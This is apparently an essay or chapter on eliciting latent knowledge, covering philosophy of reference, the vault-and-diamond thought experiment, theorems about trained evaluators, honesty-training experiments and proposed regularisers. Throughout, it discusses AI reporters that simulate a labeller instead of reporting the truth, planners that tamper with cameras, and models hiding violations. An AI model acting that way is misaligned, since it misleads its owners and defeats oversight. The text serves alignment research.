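The obvious way to resist step 6 is to name something else that ties words to things. Perhaps "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam replies that a causal theory of reference is a set of sentences, and that accepting it is "just adding more theory". The enlarged theory also has many models, and in each of them "causes" stands for a relation that makes the causal theory true. He gives the same reply to appeals to what people *would* observe if they looked, because the interpretation of "would" also depends on the model.

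Lewis thinks this is a misunderstanding of what a constraint is. If causation fixes reference, then an intended interpretation must assign to "cat" the things that actually stand in the right causal relation to the word. An interpretation doesn't meet this condition merely by making the causal theory's sentences true. Similarly, a bridge doesn't satisfy a law requiring it to hold ten tonnes just because someone paints "holds ten tonnes" on it, however those words are read.

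Lewis admits that a sceptic can keep the dispute going forever. Whatever constraint the realist describes, the sceptic can ask what gives the words of the description their reference, and the realist can only answer with more words. Lewis attributes this to the rules of debate, since the realist's description may still be correct. He explains that Putnam's reply is tempting because people like to think that our choice to use words a certain way makes a theory of reference true. But such a choice is one more thing we say or think, so it would be more theory. Lewis concludes that reference cannot be entirely up to us.

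His reply seems right. Putnam himself rejected the argument in 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*. But the reply shows only that some constraint could fix the intended interpretation, not which one does.

In the 1970s Putnam drew a different lesson from the argument. He never doubted that "cat" refers to cats. *Notes on Implicit Definitions and Truth-Value Semantics* (Andreas 2020) discusses the philosopher Hans Halvorson's objection that if the argument worked, all consistent theories would be equivalent and we would have no reason to prefer one to another. Andreas answers that the conclusion is meant to be absurd, because Putnam uses the argument to refute the realist picture. Putnam proposes instead that to understand a sentence is to know how to verify it. On this view, "'cat' refers to cats" is trivial, and any speaker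 can see that it is true.

This alternative would be dangerous if a developer applied it carelessly. If "the diamond is in the vault" meant only that a labeller would say so after watching the footage, the human simulator would be the correct translator. Putnam's view doesn't require this, because people can also verify the sentence by opening the vault and testing the stone. But then the meaning depends on checks that nobody carries out during training, so the labels don't include their results.

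### Natural properties

Lewis's own constraint is that words refer to the more *natural* classes of things where they can. The members of a natural class are objectively alike, as electrons or pieces of gold are. Most classes are arbitrary, such as the class that contains a sparrow, the coffee in a cup and someone's left shoe. On this view, similarities between things in the world fix reference, and those similarities exist whether or not anyone has thought of them.

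Naturalness comes in degrees. For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. The class of cats is much less natural than the fundamental properties, but far more natural than most classes. The intended interpretation is the one that best balances giving words natural referents against making what speakers say true. A word can therefore have an unnatural referent when speakers clearly mean it to. The standard example is "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented to describe things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise.

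The naturalness constraint would rule out many bad dictionaries for the vault. An entry that means "the diamond is present" in the training scenes and "the alarm is off" everywhere else resembles "grue", so Lewis would count it as a poor candidate. But "the screen shows a diamond" is also fairly natural, perhaps as natural as "the diamond is present". If the teacher's mistakes make "the screen shows a diamond" fit the labels better, Lewis's trade-off between fit and naturalness could favour it. The constraint therefore helps more against grue-like dictionaries than against the human simulator.

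Lewis concedes that some indeterminacy remains even among natural candidates. The philosopher W. V. Quine asked whether a word might refer to rabbits, to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to attached parts of rabbits. Lewis thinks the alternatives are at most slightly less natural than rabbits. Putnam's argument takes for granted the meanings of words such as "not" and "every". *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, asks whether the candidate meanings of these words must also differ in naturalness if Lewis is to answer Putnam.

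A deeper objection is that the division into natural and arbitrary classes may not deserve the authority Lewis gives it. Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism" because it requires classes to be real and already sorted. In 2018 Shamik Dasgupta imagined people whose concepts stand to ours roughly as "grue" stands to "green". They have their own list of privileged properties and their own standard of good theorising, by which their theories do better than ours. Dasgupta asked what makes our list objectively better than theirs. A realist can answer that our list matches the real similarities, but these people can make the corresponding claim about their list in their own terms.

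This looks like the "just more theory" dispute, and Lewis could give the same reply, that the world's similarities favour one side whatever either side says. But that wouldn't answer Dasgupta's question, which is why those similarities should matter. A similar problem arises in practice, because a predictor might compute with variables that look arbitrary to us, such as the variable *p* that was on when the screen and the room disagreed. A dictionary that is short in terms of the predictor's variables may be long in terms of physics, and vice versa. Lewis's argument is about length in terms of physics, but developers can more easily measure length in terms of the predictor's variables.

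### Causes and histories

According to causal theories, a word's history determines what it refers to. Saul Kripke argued that a name starts with some act of naming and passes from speaker to speaker, each of whom intends to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Speakers can therefore refer to someone they are badly mistaken about. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt, not Gödel, had proved the theorem Gödel is famous for. Someone whose only belief about Gödel was that he proved it would still be referring to Gödel, and the belief would be false. Putnam gave a similar account of words for natural kinds such as water.

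This is attractive for the vault because "diamond" can mean diamonds even if the labeller calls a fake a diamond. But as Putnam points out, the theory explains how speakers pass reference on and assumes that the first speaker singled something out. Gareth Evans proposed instead that a name refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that speakers express with it. Putnam notes that the main source of most people's beliefs about electrons may be textbooks. Evans's theory already handled such cases with conditions on which kinds of causal chain count, so what a name refers to depends heavily on those conditions.

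The same difficulty arises for any state inside a predictor. When a diamond sits on the pedestal, light from it enters the camera and becomes a pattern of pixels, which causes the state. Every link in this chain is a cause of the state, and in the training scenes the links always occur together, so we can't tell from the causal history alone whether the state is about the diamond or the pixels.

Lewis discusses a more extreme case, in which a brain has spent its whole life in a vat, connected to a computer that simulates a world. On a causal theory, the brain's word "Vienna" may refer to part of the computer program, because its uses of the word come from there. A predictor trained only on footage is less cut off from the world than this brain, since its footage came from real rooms with real diamonds. But the example shows that a causal theory can assign a meaning that is correct for the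 system yet useless to the person asking. Lewis thought causal theories work often but not always, and he preferred to treat causal connections as part of the description speakers use to pick something out.

### Success and interpretation from outside

Another possibility is that what speakers do with words could fix their meaning. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in the 1920s that a belief is true when the actions it leads to are useful. Later philosophers developed this into the view that a belief's content is whatever condition would make the resulting actions succeed. If someone who wants a drink goes to the fridge because of a belief, and the trip succeeds exactly when there is beer in the fridge, then the belief is that there is beer in the fridge. Putnam also held that a correspondence between words and things helps explain why using language gets people what they want, but he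 denied that use picks out a single correspondence.

A success-based account makes a state's meaning depend on what counts as success. If the owner's plans succeed when the diamond stays in the vault, the states that guide those plans are about the diamond. But the SmartVault's planner succeeds in training when people like the footage, so its states would be about how the footage looks. The account gives the intended meaning only if somebody can already tell whether the diamond is safe.

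Quine and Donald Davidson considered how an outsider without a dictionary could interpret a speaker. In Quine's example, a linguist hears a stranger say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. All the linguist's evidence fits "rabbit", but it also fits "rabbit stage" and "attached rabbit part" if the linguist adjusts the translations of other words. Quine concluded that there is no further fact about which is right. Davidson accepted this about individual words but thought it did little harm, because interpreters need the conditions under which whole sentences are true. The three-object swap supports his view, because it changes what every word refers to without changing when any sentence is true.

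To find those conditions, Davidson relied on a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about obvious matters. Applied to the reporter, this principle favours a dictionary that fits the teacher's mistakes, if charity means making as many of the teacher's answers true as possible. A sensible interpreter would make an exception for mistakes that are easy to explain, such as a labeller being fooled by a good fake. But the interpreter would have to know about the fake, and in the cases that matter only the predictor contains that information.

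### Whether a language model's words refer

These theories apply directly to language models, many of which learn mainly from text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages, though it has never seen the things the islanders write about.

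Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply with the causal theory of reference. People can refer to things they have never met and know little about, because their words come from a community that has contact with those things. The text in a model's training data has the same kind of history, unlike marks that ants happen to leave in sand, even if those marks spell a name. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this history may be enough for a model's words to refer. A sceptic can still ask whether a model has anything like the intention to use a name as others do, which Kripke's account requires.

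In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) ask whether a model's internal states, as well as its words, refer to things in the world. They draw on theories in which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so, a function it gets from a history of selection. They argue that training on human feedback can supply such functions because it rewards outputs for meeting standards about the world, such as factual accuracy. They also argue that a system does not need a camera or a body for its states to refer, and that having one would not be enough.

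Their proposal is the more useful of the two for ontology identification, because a reporter has to read internal states. But human raters reward what they believe is accurate, so their rewards, like the teacher's labels, never favour states that track the facts over states that track the raters' opinions. Philosophers discuss the same difficulty using the example of a frog that snaps at both flies and small dark pellets. Natural selection alone doesn't obviously settle whether the frog's visual state is about flies or about small dark things.

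Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model can use "diamond" to refer to diamonds and still answer as the human simulator does. Its "yes" would then be a false statement about a real diamond. The history of the word gives the sentence its meaning, but doesn't make the model base its answer on the information it has about the vault.

### A fact about reference and a way to train for it

A developer can assume that some fact makes one interpretation the intended one, since people plainly mean diamonds by "diamond". Sceptics question whether there is such a fact, but even if there is, the developer may still have no way to make training depend on it.

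Lewis's distinction between stating a constraint and meeting it also applies to training a reporter. If naturalness or causal history fixes what human words mean, it does so whether or not anyone can describe how, but training changes a reporter only through a score that a computer can calculate. If the owner adds the sentence "'diamond' refers to diamonds" to the training answers and labels it true, a reporter with the wrong dictionary can misinterpret "refers" as well and agree. Putnam's reply is weak against Lewis, but it holds for anything that reaches the reporter only as another labelled sentence. To impose the constraint itself, the developer would have to build it into the score or the reporter's design, for instance by limiting which of the predictor's states the reporter may use and how.

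The developer's task is easier in one respect, because it doesn't require answering Quine's argument that translation is indeterminate. A reporter that swapped the meanings of "diamond" and "screen" would still be good enough to guard the vault if, after every theft, it answered "no" when asked whether the diamond was there.

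## Why rewarding correct answers leaves the choice open

Rewarding correct answers is the obvious way to build the intended interpretation into a reporter's score, but it gives training no reason to prefer the direct translator to the human simulator. People label scenes in which they are sure what happened, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. Christiano and colleagues take this method as their baseline but don't rely on it, because the labels don't favor the direct translator. They find the method plausible at first sight because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, so translating its conclusions may be the most natural way to answer.

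### Two reporters with the same loss

Training adjusts a reporter to reduce its *loss*, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. For a yes-or-no question, the loss can be the share of training scenes in which the answer and the label differ. Each label is whatever the labeller concluded from the footage and the actions. The human simulator reproduces that conclusion, so its loss is zero regardless of the labeller's accuracy. The direct translator's answer differs from the label whenever the labeller and the predictor disagree. If the predictor is right about the training scenes, the translator's loss equals the labeller's error rate.

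Suppose a labeller judges 10,000 scenes and good fakes mislead them in 20. The direct translator has a loss of 0.2% and the human simulator has a loss of zero, so training favours the simulator. If the labeller makes no mistakes, both have a loss of zero. More scenes of the same kind can't make training favour the translator, because its loss can at best equal the simulator's.

Christiano and colleagues worry more about the tie between translator and simulator than about errors in the labels. They argue that if a training method favoured the translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so when the labels contained a few errors. Developers could then keep errors rare by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, or by having an AI critic point out how the labeller might be wrong. They could also recheck the few examples that do most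 to push the reporter towards simulation. The standard might still be very strict, because although a reporter that learns from 10,000 examples can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, one that needs a billion examples may need fewer than one error in a billion. Yudkowsky, in an essay they cite, gives errors more weight. He expects that for a sufficiently powerful system, the best way to fit the labels will always involve modelling the person who gives them.

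### Three ways to get better labels

The human simulator scores as well as an honest reporter because the labels come from someone who has only the information the simulator bases its answers on. Labels from a better-informed source might give the honest reporter a higher score. Christiano and colleagues test such proposals through a game in which a "builder" suggests a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible case where it produces a bad reporter. One clear failure is enough to reject a method, even if the case is unlikely.

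The builder could start by taking labels from a trusted insider, who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the label wrong.

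But a reporter could instead check for all hundred flaws and find number 9. This reporter makes the best inference it can with human concepts. It gets a label wrong only when the operator's trick also fools the predictor, in which case the direct translator gets the label wrong too. It fails later, when the AI running the vault exploits something people have no concept for. In the breaker's example, the AI exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory through an innocent-looking sequence of actions.

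AI assistants could help people learn concepts they lack by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that developers can train such assistants to be competent and honest. The operator could then stage cases of tampering that no unaided person would understand, and a reporter limited to the old human concepts would mislabel those cases.

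The breaker replies that this may take too much computation. Gradient descent only has to find a model that predicts well, whereas the assistants have to find explanations that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might need far more computation to train. They want a method that takes little more computation than training the predictor alone, since otherwise developers may not use it. Within that limit, the assistants may not discover everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that uses the best understanding people can reach within the same limit will match every label but miss any tampering beyond that understanding.

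The builder's last idea, which Christiano and colleagues call *imitative generalisation*, is to give people the results of gradient descent directly. A computer searches through possible changes to the labeller's picture of the world, estimates how well a person would forecast after adopting each one, and keeps the best. This might give the labeller all of the predictor's knowledge. But it fails if the picture that gives the best forecasts doesn't include diamonds or robbers. The labeller could then forecast the footage expertly but would not know how to label a question about the diamond, which is the ontology identification problem again.

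Christiano and colleagues think progress is still possible. They imagine aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the program running, we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. The right match might also be obvious once we had it. They want to explain how people would recognise it, but they have no general account. Without one, a search for the match could again find a human simulator.

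Each of these counterexamples requires a stranger situation than the one before. The simulator that ties with the baseline fails whenever a clever person could fool an observer, while the last counterexample requires a predictor whose best model contains no familiar objects. So better labels would probably help a great deal if the predictor were only somewhat more capable than people, but they would not give the guarantee that Christiano and colleagues want.

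### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues formalised the argument about labels as theorems in June 2026. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. As before, chance nodes stand for facts about the environment. A decision node stands for what the AI system, or agent, chooses, and an arrow into it means that the agent has that information when it chooses. A utility node stands for the score that training tries to maximise.

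In their main example, an AI system reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The diagram has these nodes:

- *Y* is whether the sun shone.
- *M₁*, *M₂* and *M₃* are the measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Arrows run to them from *Y*, because sunshine affects the measurements.
- *Q* is the question.
- *D* is the answer, with arrows from the question and the measurements.
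- *U* is the score. For a question about a measurement, it is 1 if the answer matches the report and 0 otherwise.

Nobody has measured the sunshine, so no arrow runs from *Y* to *U*. Developers can ask the system whether the sun shone, but the score for its answer cannot depend directly on whether it did.

The diagram also represents changes in the environment. If the temperature usually averages 10°C and the reports start coming from hotter countries, the node *M₁* gets a new distribution with an average of, say, 20°C. An agent is *robustly capable* if it gets the highest possible expected score under every such change. For example, the instrument that measures wind might jam and always show "no wind", while the developers check answers against another weather station. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault would stop repeating the reading and work out the wind from the other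 measurements.

### Three theorems

By Theorem 4.1, honest and truthful answers coincide for a capable enough agent whose observations settle the question. If the observations settle *Y*, the correct model of the environment gives its true value a probability of 1. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent whose score is close to the best possible under every change to the environment must have a nearly correct model. Once the agent's error in that probability is below one half, it gives the true value a probability above one half, so its best guess is true.

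Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when the observations don't settle the question. Suppose a football referee is paid for every call that an infallible video check confirms after the match. He earns most by giving the call he thinks most likely to be correct, even though some of those calls will be wrong. Statisticians have long known similar ways to pay forecasters for honest probabilities, but those payments depend on the outcome. Friedl and colleagues point out that training is harder, because it must produce a system that stays honest after deployment, when its answers are no longer rewarded.

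The other two theorems replace the infallible check with an evaluator, *E*, who rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. Theorem 5.1 concerns *learnable mistakes*. An evaluator makes these if, for some question and some observations in training, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth:

argmax_y Pr(E = y | Q, observations) ≠ argmax_y Pr(Y = y | Q, observations)

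Here "argmax" is the value of *y* with the highest probability, and the observations are the agent's. The theorem then implies that every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer rather than its own best guess.

Suppose, for example, that certain footage contains faint traces of a fake. The diamond is gone in 95% of such scenes, but the labeller says it is present in 90% of them. An agent that answers "present" gets an average reward of 0.9, and one that answers "gone" gets 0.1. Now suppose instead that the labeller always sees the truth but presses the wrong button 5% of the time. The most probable label is then the true one, so honest answers still get the highest average reward. For this theorem, whether the labeller's mistakes follow a pattern matters more than how many there are.

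The theorem is about agents that get the best possible score, so it doesn't refute Christiano and colleagues' hope that training could tolerate a few errors. A developer could add a penalty to the loss so that the translator has the lower total, even though its loss alone is slightly higher.

Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. It assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them. Under these conditions, the strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

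The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable true answer and agreeing with the evaluator. In training the evaluator is always right, so the same behaviour is best for both goals. Outside training the evaluator is sometimes wrong, and then the goals require different answers. An agent that always aims to agree with the evaluator is robustly capable in training, so it is one of the agents that an indifferent strategy may produce. For example, even if a software engineer correctly labels every piece of code in a training set, the trained system could still approve code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

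### What the theorems do not show

Theorem 5.2 establishes that training may go wrong, but it gives no probability. Its conclusion depends largely on the assumption of indifference. Gradient descent is not itself indifferent, since a given architecture and starting point lead to some solutions far more often than others. But Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so the theorem applies when developers cannot tell which solutions their method is more likely to produce. It doesn't apply if they have good reason to expect the translator, perhaps because they penalise other reporters or can read the system's internal states. The "impossibility" in the paper's title therefore means only that methods relying solely on the agent's behaviour cannot provide certainty. Friedl and colleagues suggest using evidence about internal states to give feedback.

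The theorems also rest on Friedl and colleagues' assumption of shared variables, so they leave out ontology mismatch. The weather system has a variable for sunshine, and "Was it sunny?" refers to it. The agents in the theorems fail even though nothing needs translating, and a reporter with a scrambled dictionary lies outside the theorems altogether. (The results do extend to systems that are not agents in the ordinary sense, such as the proposed Scientist AI.)

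Sources also disagree about what kind of failure this is. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent with the wrong goal, which could give the true answer but aims for agreement instead. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the main problem is the reporter's structure rather than its goal. On perfect data, "just figure out the answer" seems a simpler goal than "predict what humans think", which adds a step. But if the predictor is large and its concepts are strange, it may be easier for the reporter to reason directly from the footage than to learn to read the predictor. The reporter may be trying to find the truth but lack the ability to answer harder questions, because it learned from ones people could answer.

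Either reporter would give the vault's owner the same wrong "yes", but they need different fixes. Removing every incentive to please the labeller would not fix a reporter that never uses information from the predictor.

### Whether training finds the right translation anyway

Equal loss doesn't by itself show that training will pick the wrong reporter, because some version of it holds for everything a network learns. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, as Goodman's "grue" shows. The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Networks still generalise well in practice, because real problems have regularities and training tends to find them. An optimist can expect the same of reporters. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so training may by default find a reporter that reads off the result.

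This is a good reply to anyone who treats Theorem 5.2 as a forecast. But we trust other kinds of generalisation because we have checked them on many unseen cases, and nobody has a comparable record for translating unfamiliar concepts. The appeal to regularity also supports both reporters, since human reasoning is regular too.

Experiments by Collin Burns and colleagues in 2023, discussed in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, provide some evidence for the optimistic view. The researchers trained strong language models on the answers of weaker ones, and the strong models corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes. They did so more reliably after unsupervised training on material related to the task. This suggests that a model with a clear concept of the right answer may learn to use that concept more easily than it learns the weaker model's errors. But the strong models also copied some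 errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* argues that systematic errors, such as raters' tendency to reward agreement with the user, are the most likely to be learned. These are learnable mistakes of the kind in Theorem 5.1.

A decisive experiment would use questions that labellers predictably get wrong. The experimenters would need to know the true answers independently, have evidence that the model contains them, and keep all such questions out of training. A direct translator would then give the true answer, while a human simulator would give the labellers' answer. Repeating the test with wider gaps between the model and the labellers would show whether a good result was likely to last. To test for ontology mismatch, the model would also have to represent the subject in unfamiliar terms. Language models that learn from human writing may be too easy a test because their terms may be too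 familiar.

### Experiments on honesty training

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, was an early attempt at suitable tests. Measurement tampering makes the measurements indicate success when the real outcome is a failure, as the photograph over the camera lens does. The benchmarks test whether a method can pick out such cases when every measurement looks good. Roger and colleagues urged researchers developing ways to control how models generalise to test those methods on tampering, and thought the AI systems of the time were good enough for much of this work.

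Later work on honesty training often tests honesty on easier questions. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains models in two stages to express how confident they are in their answers. Its questions come from public datasets of facts, so people already know the answers. The paper shows that models can learn this kind of honesty from few labelled examples, but not that it extends to questions people would label wrongly.

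Models that censor some topics come closer to the right test, because they may have information that they don't report. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), researchers further trained two Chinese models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on several datasets meant to encourage honesty. As a control, they also used Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and responses. Training on Alpaca produced high honesty scores too. But when another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rewrote Alpaca's responses, the models trained on them scored about the same as the baseline without further training.

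The researchers suggest that the original datasets may have led the models to adopt non-Chinese values. If so, some of the gain came from imitating a different group of people, which is closer to human simulation than to translation. Without the control, the experiment would have looked like straightforward evidence that honesty training carries over.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared honesty training with a separately trained "observer" that answers queries. The honesty training used responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to train Qwen3.6-27B, which the researchers acknowledge is a mismatch. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best of nine honesty-trained versions averaged 0.864. Telling the model to disclose its intentions, thoughts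 and motivations truthfully as well raised the average to 0.884, so honesty training alone had not drawn out everything the model could report. The observer still scored very slightly higher.

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from everything else. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to confess, on request, to any violations of its instructions or policies in its latest response. A separate language model judges whether the confession is accurate, and the confession's reward depends only on that judgement. Willison (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers' comparison with an "anonymous tip line", except that a model that confesses also keeps any reward its misbehaviour earned.

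OpenAI described the method as an early proof of concept in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The researchers tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as problems that a model can only solve by cheating and questions about obscure facts. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the trained model was much more likely to confess than the ordinary one. It also warns that confessions may become less reliable if developers use them to train away the behaviour models confess to.

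Confession training removes one motive for hiding misbehaviour, but it still relies on an evaluator. If the judge predictably misses some kind of violation, then by Theorem 5.1 the highest-scoring confession leaves it out. Researchers deliberately provoked the misbehaviour in the tests and knew what to look for, so the results are weaker evidence about violations that no judge would recognise. Confessions also concern the model's own conduct rather than facts about the outside world, such as the location of a diamond.

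*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* comes closest to training on flawed feedback and testing for something better. Alec Harris and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to each training example, then describe a better evaluator when they use the model. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on responses with four political slants, then asked for unbiased ones. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions and 49.4% with shuffled descriptions. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost by training on slanted responses.

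Their other experiment used sums of one-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned *s* points, where *s* measured how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt included a description that stated its value. The researchers then tested the model with *s* at zero, outside that range. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without the descriptions. The results varied a lot between the nine training runs, three of which didn't overcome the original model's tendency to agree.

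The model did generalise to a stricter evaluator, but its training gave it more help than the vault's owner could. Whenever *s* was below 1, honest disagreement already received a higher reward than false agreement, so the model only had to continue a trend it had seen. The vault's owner could ask for the answer that would satisfy an evaluator who sees everything, but no training scene would show which answer that is when the footage misleads every labeller.

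## Preferring simpler, faster or more consistent reporters

If no training scene can show which answer is honest, developers can still score a reporter on something besides its answers, such as its size or the time it takes. A *regulariser* is a penalty of this kind, which training adds to the loss:

total = loss on the labelled questions + λ × penalty

The weight of the penalty is set by λ. If the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, so whichever has the smaller penalty has the lower total, even when λ is small. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only training that depends on behaviour. Christiano and colleagues proposed five such penalties and found a counterexample to each.

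### Penalising complexity

The human simulator has to contain everything the labeller believes about the world, a procedure for drawing inferences from those beliefs, and a way of extracting the video from the predictor. The translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. It can leave out how thieves behave, because the predictor already accounts for that. So a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, is one such penalty. Developers could also train a separate reporter for a single question. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need most of its model.

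However, the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine predictors that describe the world at ever lower levels of physics. As an invented example, suppose the simulator always takes 10 million bits to describe and each lower level adds 3 million bits to the translator.

| Predictor reasons about | Simulator (million bits) | Translator (million bits) | Penalty favours |
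|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | 10 | 3 | Translator |
| Molecules | 10 | 6 | Translator |
| Atoms | 10 | 9 | Translator |
| Fields | 10 | 12 | Simulator |

A reporter for a single question would only delay the switch. If its translator grew by 1 million bits with each level and the simulator stayed at 10 million, the translator would become longer than the simulator at the eleventh level. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example isn't realistic and that the levels of physics can't go on forever. But they suspect other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translation may already be complicated for existing networks.

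A second-hand simulator, which reuses the predictor's own model of people, could win more easily. If reuse cut the bits needed to specify the simulator from 10 million to 1 million, the simulator would win even in the first row. Christiano and colleagues set this case aside because blocking the reuse would still leave a simulator that models people on its own. But the second-hand simulator seems the more pressing problem for someone training a reporter on a language model.

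Networks seem to prefer simple rules even without a penalty for complexity. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024), researchers trained a transformer on strings of *a*'s followed by an equal number of *b*'s. The model first learned to follow one of the two rules that define this language, and only later both. The researchers attribute this order to the rules' relative simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes each, though they present the argument as informal.

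This doesn't tell a developer which reporter would be simple for a network. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which examines an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs, points out that every predictor favours simplicity under *some* measure of description length. On that view, finding that networks favour simple functions is only the start of an explanation, since we still have to ask why that measure of simplicity suits the problem. For a reporter, the relevant measure is the length of a translation written in the predictor's variables, and nobody knows that length in advance.

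### Penalising computation time

The simulator has to run the labeller's whole model to answer even one question, while the translator only looks up what the predictor has already computed. This suggests penalizing the reporter's running time. A large predictor is again a problem, because if it has 10¹³ nodes, the translator might have to examine a great many of them to answer any question.

But the simulator's running time may grow too. Nobody can do exact inference about the real world. An observer who sees an encrypted message, for example, would have to break the code to infer the contents. So a simulator can often improve its answers by computing for longer, whereas the translator reuses inference the predictor has already done. This may save the translator more work as the predictor gets bigger.

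Translation stops saving computation if the training scenes are easy. A simulator that can work out every scene with modest effort needs a fixed amount of computation, and translating from a large enough predictor takes more. Scenes that are too hard don't help either, since neither reporter could decode an encrypted message, for example. The developer needs scenes with reliable labels where inference is hard for the simulator and reading the predictor takes less computation than any other way of avoiding that inference. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out such a dataset, and they think penalizing computation is much more promising than penalizing complexity.

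Later critics of speed penalties pointed out that the fastest way to answer a fixed set of questions is often to store the answers in a table, which is useless for new questions. Even a milder penalty can damage generalisation. Suppose a network learns to predict how balls bounce in a box, and in training the balls mostly hit their near neighbours. A fast network would check only for those collisions and fail once the balls mixed. A developer can discourage such shortcuts by penalising complexity as well, but then the translator's length counts against it again. The right balance between the two penalties might exist, but knowing that doesn't help a developer much in finding it.

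### Penalising reliance on late-computed variables

The predictor computes the forecast video last. The simulator needs that video, but the translator needs only the variables that represent the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. So developers could penalize a reporter for all the computation used to produce the activations it reads. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the work itself.

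In the earlier example, a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen that later rips. Suppose the predictor works forwards through the hour and each minute takes one unit of computation. The robber takes the diamond at minute 10 and the screen rips at minute 50. The translator can answer "no" after 10 units, but the simulator needs 50, because its answer depends on whether the labeller will notice, and that can't be determined until the screen rips.

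Christiano and colleagues show that this penalty fails when the robber is more careful. At minute 5, he tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens. He doesn't decide whether to steal the diamond until minute 30, and he will steal it only if nobody can find out. The translator needs 30 units to give an honest answer, but a bad reporter could stop as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* the labeller will think so. It stops at minute 5 and answers "yes", which is wrong if the robber goes ahead.

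Training would favour this shortcut if it ever saved time without causing a wrong answer. This would happen in a scene where a robber tampers with the camera, then loses his nerve and leaves. The diamond is safe, so the label is "yes", and the bad reporter gives that answer in 5 units of time instead of 30.

The vault's planner could make such scenes common, even though they sound rare. It searches for plans that end with a good video and a "yes" from the reporter. If early tampering is the only kind that gets a "yes", the search will favour it.

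### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. To find the diamond, it might test whether the 38th node equals the 187th. That test would give meaningless answers on a predictor whose nodes stood for other things. The simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with almost any predictor that represents these in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that rises with the number of predictors a reporter would work with.

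Their reasoning is that a translator works as a dictionary for the predictor, so it also contains a lot of information about the predictor. In their algorithm, the penalty is roughly the size of the reporter plus the size of the predictor, minus the size of the simplest predictor that would work with the same reporter. Suppose the predictor takes 1,000 units to describe, the translator 300 and the simulator 100. If nothing simpler than the real predictor works with the translator, its penalty is 300 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 300. If a crude predictor of 50 units is enough for the simulator, its penalty is 100 + 1,000 − 50 = 1,050, so the translator has the lower penalty even though it is longer.

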